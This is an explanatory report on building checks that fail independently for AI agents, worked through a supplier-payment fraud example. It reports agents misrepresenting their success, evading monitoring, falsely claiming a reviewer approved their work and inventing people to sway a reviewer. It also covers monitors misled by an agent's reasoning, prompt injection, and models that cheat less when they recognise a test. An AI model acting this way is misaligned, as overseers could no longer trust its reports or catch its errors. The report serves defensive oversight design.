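The agent's writing can also mislead automated checkers. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught the incidents, and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

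The checker in Claude Code's "auto mode", which decides whether an action can go ahead without a person's approval, avoids part of this problem. Anthropic explains that the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and the material made the checker worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the number of dangerous actions it missed even further, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the checker doesn't receive what the agent has read, it can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

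The checker still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't necessarily allow the agent to delete it.

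The checker's two stages also show that an extra stage can weaken a check. A fast filter examines each action, and a slower one reconsiders only the actions the first one flags. An action goes ahead if either stage clears it. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

### Records that the agent can't change

Some evidence comes from systems the agent doesn't control. If the company's phone system keeps its own record of calls, the manager can see whether anyone called the supplier's number on file. The approval system can also record whether the manager approved a change. If the agent can't edit these records, it can't rewrite them to support a false claim.

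Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by who could have altered it, from the agent's own account, through logs that its provider controls, to records that an outside witness can vouch for. But a record that nobody can alter can still mislead if it is incomplete. They cite a verification provider that observed 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because its copies might have been incomplete. Most of those copies ended exactly at its software's size limit. A digital fingerprint of such a copy would prove that nobody had changed it, but not that it contained the whole page.

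Zhang argues that when a data system produces a result, it should also record what the result covers. Even a very capable model can't work out later that a list was incomplete if the system never reported this. Repeating the query may not work either, because the data may have changed.

In Zhang's test for claims about data, a program certifies a claim only if it is true for every result consistent with the system's record. In the earlier example, the agent received 100 of 343 accounts.

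- **"There are 343 accounts."** The program certifies this, because the system recorded the total.
- **"There are 100 accounts."** The program rejects this for the same reason.
- **"Twelve of the accounts meet a further condition."** If the agent counted 12 on the first page, the true number could be anywhere from 12 to 12 + 243, or 255, so the program can't certify the claim.
- **"None of the accounts is in Ohio."** The program can't certify this either, because 243 accounts are missing.

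This test covers claims about what a database contains, but not claims about the world. Similarly, a phone record can show that the company called the supplier and how long the call lasted, but not that the supplier confirmed the account number. To check that, the manager needs a recording of the call or an employee who made it.

### What a human approver can judge

Companies often rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. They may find it easier to judge whether a plan is what they want than whether a technical command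 is safe.

A study commissioned by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

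The published figures also show how often the person and the automated checker failed together.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers' and auto mode's misses had been independent, they would have both missed about 100 of the same commands, not 110. The correlation is small (about 0.09), but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%). Requiring approval from both would have reduced auto mode's misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%, so the human check added very little here, even though a person is a different kind of checker from a model.

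Reviewing many prompts seemed to make people less careful. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the manager in the payment example caught only 5% of frauds and the other two checks each independently missed 5%, the three would together miss

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0024,

or about 1 fraud in 420. Without the manager, they would miss 1 in 400.

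Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned them off or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share is above 40% for users with about 750 sessions, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. This may reflect justified trust in the agent, but it also means a company can't assume its approval step is still in use.

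An attentive manager can use the agent's own description to judge whether the payment is unusually large, whether the company uses this supplier and whether the request follows company policy, but can't tell from it whether the agent left out a warning.

Demir was in a better position than a typical approver because he could run the code instead of relying on the agent's description of it. But AISI notes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people staying vigilant.

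### Misled, mistaken or acting for itself

Why an agent goes wrong partly determines which channels it threatens. An outsider may mislead it by hiding instructions in an e-mail or web page (prompt injection). The agent may also make an honest mistake or pursue its own goals.

An outsider who takes control of an agent also gains its access. An honest mistake usually spreads less widely. It gets into the agent's summary and report, but the agent doesn't try to hide it. An agent pursuing its own ends could choose which request to make and when, and might alter any evidence it can reach.

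The table applies this to five possible checks on the supplier's new account.

| Check | Outsider misleads the agent | Agent is mistaken | Agent pursues its own ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager reads the agent's summary | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Second model compares the request with the e-mail | At risk, because it reads the same e-mail | Can catch a wrong account number | At risk if the agent can alter the e-mail |
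| Manager reads a log that the agent can edit | At risk | May contain the same mistake | At risk |
| Manager reads the phone system's own call record | Shows whether a call took place | Shows whether a call took place | At risk only if the agent can enter the phone system |
| Employee calls the number on file | At risk if the agent can change the number | Can catch a wrong account number | At risk if the agent can change the number |

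Hiding malicious text from one of the checkers can help against prompt injection. In Claude Code, one program scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions, while the auto mode checker judges the agent's actions without seeing that text. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan, influence the agent, and make it take an action that looks acceptable to a checker that hasn't read the attacker's text.

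Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. The test was a poor measure of how much the extra layers contributed, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average even without them. The testers had also designed the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who could practise on the current system might do better.

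Real cases don't always fit into one column of the table. Before the 2026 incidents became public, Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, and it found no such behavior in the four incidents it later assessed. AISI concluded that its agent had acted to complete the assigned task. Yet that agent invented people to influence a reviewer, much as an agent with its own goals might. An agent trying only to finish its task can still threaten the other channels if a check blocks it.

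## Building and testing channels that fail separately

Most pairs of checks overlap somewhat, but not so much that the second is worthless. A company can find out how much its own checks overlap, remove some of what they share, and test the overlap that remains.

### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the checker, which technical components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. Auditors have traditionally treated independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money.

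| Grade | Who controls the checker | What it shares with the agent | What evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs that an outsider witnesses |
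| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and no route to the data | Records from hardware that can prove which program produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary needs only one weakness. A regulator's auditor who runs the agent's model on the agent's account of events gets a 0. If a supplier won't disclose which model its product uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

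In the payment example, the manager shares no model with the agent but reads only the agent's summary. The grade for evidence is therefore 0, and so is the overall grade.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades rather than only the lowest, because a 1 on one scale doesn't necessarily give as much protection as a 1 on another. In their calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 find between 0% and 51.6% of the type of fault they handle worst.

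### The audit that surfaces 5.9% of faults

Those calculations concern an agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags discrepancies. In a conventional internal audit, one of the company's own teams checks this agent with a second one from the same model family, using logs that the provider controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model predicts that this audit would detect 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect.

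The calculation assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a common cause that defeats both agents (a beta factor of 0.9). Of every 1,000 faults that the first agent misses, 900 also get past the second because of this common cause. The second agent catches about 99 of the other 100. The calculation also assumes that the team reports only 60% of what its agent finds, so about 59 of the original 1,000 are reported.

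Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs rather than measuring them. When they varied the common-cause share from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors would find through their own tests, so 5.9% is not an estimate of how well real internal audits work.

The audit misses every fault in two further categories, in which an operator rewrites the log or two agents collude to suppress a finding. This result follows from the assumption that only tamper-evident records can reveal such faults.

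The comparisons between audits are more informative than any single figure. An outside firm that uses the agent's model family and tamper-evident records finds 8.9% of the type of fault it handles worst. An internal team with different models, a fixed-rule program and even stronger records finds 51.6%, or 30.6% under a more cautious assumption about how different the models are. If the assumptions are roughly right, a company may gain more from changing what its checkers use than from hiring outsiders.

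### Separate sources of evidence

All three original payment checks depend on one e-mail, so the most useful change is to give each check a different source. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that counting distinct evidence sources was as safe as counting votes and blocked fewer correct payments.

The agent should be able to read the supplier's bank details, the order history and the call log without being able to edit them.

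Approvals need their own record too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about as many. Some falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. The payment system should therefore look up the manager's approval in the approval system instead of relying on the agent's claim.

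Calling the supplier on a number already on file removes the dependence on its mailbox, but only if that number did not also come by e-mail. A fraudster could e-mail a new phone number for the supplier in March and a new bank account in April, and the company would then call the fraudster to confirm the account. A change of phone number therefore needs the same checks as a change of bank account. The employee should also ask the supplier to state the new account number, because a busy person may agree to whatever number the caller reads out.

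A company that matches each invoice against the order and the delivery receipt no longer relies on the invoice alone as evidence that it owes money. Purchasing staff create the order and warehouse staff record the delivery, so a convincing invoice isn't enough to get paid for goods that never arrived. But the match doesn't show where the money should go. A real invoice for real goods can carry a fraudster's account number and still agree with the other two documents on every item and price.

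If the agent itself compares the documents and reports the result, the match is just another claim. An ordinary program with fixed rules can make the comparison without relying on a model's judgement, and persuasive wording in an e-mail won't affect its result. Ghanem argues that the weakness of such programs is limited coverage rather than a lack of independence, because they catch only the kinds of fault that someone wrote rules for.

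A fixed-rule program can still share a source of error with the agent. If both read records through the same connection, both may receive the same incomplete list. If one person configured the agent and wrote the rules, a single misunderstanding can affect both. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a safety-rule package that silently failed to load most of its rules, so a company should check which rules are running.

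The payment system can supply the information on the manager's approval screen, so that the manager doesn't depend on the agent's summary. But if the screen also shows that an AI model has approved the payment, the manager may simply agree. Ghanem recommends recording the person's judgement before revealing the machine's, and cites research in which this order reduced over-reliance. Ghanem also proposes to test the hypothesis that this order makes people's misses more independent of the machine's.

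### Signed authorisations

An agent may make a payment hours after its user gave the instruction. The merchant and the bank then have only the agent's word for what the user wanted. New payment standards try to remove this dependence.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses "mandates", signed digital documents in which any later change can be detected. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes two kinds, a checkout mandate for what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate for how the user wants to pay. Both start as "open" mandates that set limits, such as a budget. They become "closed" when they authorise a specific amount for a finished order, which binds the approval to that order.

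Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, links a user's authorisation to a cryptographic key that identifies the user. Card issuers, payment networks and merchants can then check what the user authorised without relying on the agent's logs.

A signed mandate proves what the user allowed, but not that the purchase is sensible. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $500 on office chairs without asking again. A fake shop could still mislead the agent into paying $500 for chairs that don't exist, unless the user had limited purchases to approved shops. The mandate also depends on the security of the signing key, since anyone who controls the key can sign a false mandate.

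The FIDO Alliance is developing standards for agents' payments in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. A second group is working on how users delegate actions to agents, including how to distinguish actions started by the user from those started by the agent. AP2's first version supports card payments and similar methods, with bank transfers planned for later. A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer therefore can't yet rely on AP2.

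### The payment example, redesigned

Suppose the company rebuilds its process using the measures that are already available.

1. The agent reads the e-mail and requests the change. It can't edit the supplier's record, the call log or the payment system's rules.
2. An employee calls the supplier's office landline, using the number from the original contract. The supplier states the new account number, and the employee types it into the payment system.
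3. A fixed-rule program checks that this number is the same as the one in the agent's request, that the invoice matches the order and the receipt, and that the bank confirms the account holder's name.
4. The payment system shows the manager the old and new account numbers, the amount and the record of the call. The manager approves with a security key, and the signature covers those details.

In an emergency, the help desk can pay the supplier's old account, but it can't change the account number. If the supplier has closed the old account, the money will usually come back, so the company loses time but not the money.

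The table shows what a fraudster would need under each design. "Matching account" means one that passes the bank's name check.

| What the fraudster controls or deceives | Original checks | Redesigned checks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's mailbox | Enough alone | Also needs the supplier's phone line and a matching account |
| Company's mail system | Enough alone | Also needs the supplier's phone line and a matching account |
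| Agent | Enough alone | Also needs the supplier's phone line and a matching account |
| Emergency help desk | Enough alone | Can't redirect the payment |
| Supplier's bookkeeper, who also answers the phone | Enough alone | Also needs a matching account |
| Payment system | Enough alone | Enough alone |

The minimal cut sets for the mailbox, the mail system and the agent each grow from one member to three. (Instead of the phone line, a fraudster could use the employee who makes the call or the record with the supplier's number.) An honest mistake by the agent is also no longer enough, because the program will detect that the agent's account number differs from the supplier's.

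The second AI model is no longer one of the checks, though the company could keep it to filter out crude frauds before anyone picks up the phone.

Suppose that 5% of fraudsters who control the mailbox can also take over the phone line, and that 20% can get a matching account. If these abilities are independent, 1% of these fraudsters would succeed, compared with nearly all of them before. A well-organised group might have both abilities, so the company shouldn't assume the rate is as low as 1%. But even if every fraudster who could take over the phone line could also get a matching account, only 5% would succeed.

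The payment system is still a minimal cut set by itself, and the redesign makes it a more attractive target because more of the checks now run there. Someone who controls it can change the rules, the manager's screen and the payment. If staff can reset their payment-system passwords and replace their security keys by e-mail, the company's mail system may again be a cut set by itself. Requiring a second administrator to approve these resets and replacements would help, as long as no one person can use both administrators' accounts.

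### Measuring joint failures

Cut sets show what could make the checks fail together, but not how often they do. One measure of this is the coincident-failure ratio, the observed number of joint misses divided by the number expected if the checks were independent. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checks fail together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose the company tests two checks on 1,000 planted frauds and each misses 50. If the checks fail independently, the expected number of frauds missed by both is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5. If both miss 10, the ratio of observed to expected joint misses is 4. With only 10 joint misses, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7.

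A ratio close to 1 can mislead if one check is poor. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the ratio for the human testers and the automated checker was only 1.1, but the testers missed so many dangerous commands that the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.16. The company should report the joint miss rate with the ratio.

Ghanem compares how often a checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses independently planted ones. If the checker misses 20% of the agent's errors and 5% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and a test that used only planted errors would understate the checker's miss rate on the agent's errors by a factor of four. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, also insists on testing with the agent's own errors. Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves,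 although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault, because two checks may be independent for one type and correlated for another. A company should also repeat the test whenever it changes a model, and replace the test cases regularly in case an adversary learns what they are.

### Three or more checks

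Han gives an example in which each check accepts 30% of wrong answers and the correlation between checks is 0.3. If five checks were independent, 0.24% of wrong answers would pass all five. With the correlation, 4.9% pass, about 20 times as many. The first check catches 70% of wrong answers, but the fifth catches about 26% of those that reach it, because the earlier checks have already caught the easy ones.

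Testing two checkers can't show whether they fail together because of a common cause or because some faults are harder to catch. In an example from Ghanem and Al-Bander, two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and 4.94% get past both under either explanation. With a common cause, 4.65% of faults get past three checkers and 4.64% get past nine. If faults instead vary gradually in difficulty, 3.20% get past three and 0.94% get past nine. A company deciding whether to add more checkers therefore needs to test at least three together, and would need roughly 1,300 test faults to distinguish 3.20% from 4.65% with reasonable confidence.

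Measuring rarer failures takes far more data. For three checks that each miss 5% of frauds, independence predicts one joint miss in 8,000 frauds. In a test with 1,000 frauds, one joint miss would give a ratio of 8 and none would give a ratio of 0, but either result would be weak evidence about whether the checks fail independently. With no joint misses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which is 24 times the prediction.

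Ordinary business records won't reveal a fraud that every check misses, because it looks like an ordinary payment. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) measured a similar problem in systems where an AI checker decides which of a cheap model's answers to accept. The error rate that the system calculated through its own checker stayed at 3%, while the true rate reached 32%. The company needs information from outside the checks, such as suppliers' complaints about missing payments or a detailed investigation of a random sample of approved requests.

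Testing each check separately won't reveal whether their errors coincide. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated majority votes among five checks, keeping the error rate of a single check constant. The vote raised accuracy from 66% to 77% when the errors were independent, but lowered it to 65% when an adversary had aligned them.

### Models that recognise tests

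Planted frauds are useful only if the checkers treat them like real ones, and some AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when one added line described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%).

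Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

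A company therefore can't correct for this by assuming that real performance is somewhat worse than test performance. Developers also don't always report the size of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

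The coincident-failure ratio measured in a test can be too high or too low. Suppose two models recognise the same half of the planted frauds as tests and catch all of them, and each independently misses 10% of the other half. Each model then misses 5% of the planted frauds and both miss 0.5%, so the ratio is 2. Real frauds don't look like tests, so each model misses 10% of them, both miss 1%, and the ratio is 1. The test therefore makes the checks look more correlated than they are, even though it shows only half their real joint miss rate.

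Employees who know that a fraud drill is under way will probably be more careful than usual. Mixing planted frauds with real requests makes the planted ones harder to recognise as tests, and comparing the results with frauds that the company discovers later can reveal a difference between performance in drills and in normal work. Fixed-rule programs avoid this problem because they apply the same rules whether a fraud is real or planted.

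### What extra checks cost

Three checks that each independently refuse 2% of honest requests together refuse about 5.9% of them. If the company receives 1,000 honest requests and 5 fraudulent ones in a year, it wrongly refuses about 59 of the honest ones. Even if the checks catch every fraud, about 92% of their refusals are mistakes. Staff who see this may start to assume any refusal is a mistake.

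Correlation helps with honest requests, because if all three checks refuse the same ones, they refuse only 2% in total. Ideally, checks would miss different frauds but refuse the same honest requests.

Several checks may all refuse an honest request because it is unusual, while a careful fraudster makes a request look ordinary. Han shows that adding checks can do harm in such cases. In one example, a check accepts an average of 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the first check helps. But few correct answers are of a kind that the checks almost always accept, and with enough checks, most of the answers that get through are wrong.

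A checker that changes requests as well as refusing them can introduce new errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) shows that such a checker is worth having only if it repairs more errors than it introduces. Suppose an agent gets 95% of account numbers right. A checker detects 80% of the errors and repairs 90% of those, which fixes 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6% of all requests. If it also flags 10% of the correct numbers and makes half of those wrong, it introduces errors into 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.75% of all requests, so the company would be better off without it.

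Calling suppliers takes time, especially if they are in another time zone or don't answer. If the delay makes a payment late, the company may lose a discount or wait longer for its next delivery. Lockout is worse, because even an honest supplier may be unable to confirm anything if it has moved offices and lost its old number.

These problems create pressure to add a fallback, but an easy one can undo the redesign. A safer fallback for a supplier that has lost its number would use a second contact registered in advance, then a waiting period while the company notifies every address and number on file. The company should also count how many payments use the fallback. If most of the 59 wrongly refused requests go through it, the employees who handle them will see almost only honest requests and may stop looking closely.

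The company can reduce all of these costs by using the full set of checks only where a mistake would be hard to undo. Ghanem suggests that a responsible person set limits in advance within which an agent can take reversible actions, and that staff review a sample of those actions afterwards. A bank transfer is often hard to reverse, but a small payment for a matched invoice to an account the supplier has used for years carries little risk of this fraud. A request to change that account should wait for the phone call, even if the invoice is small, because every later payment will go to the new account.
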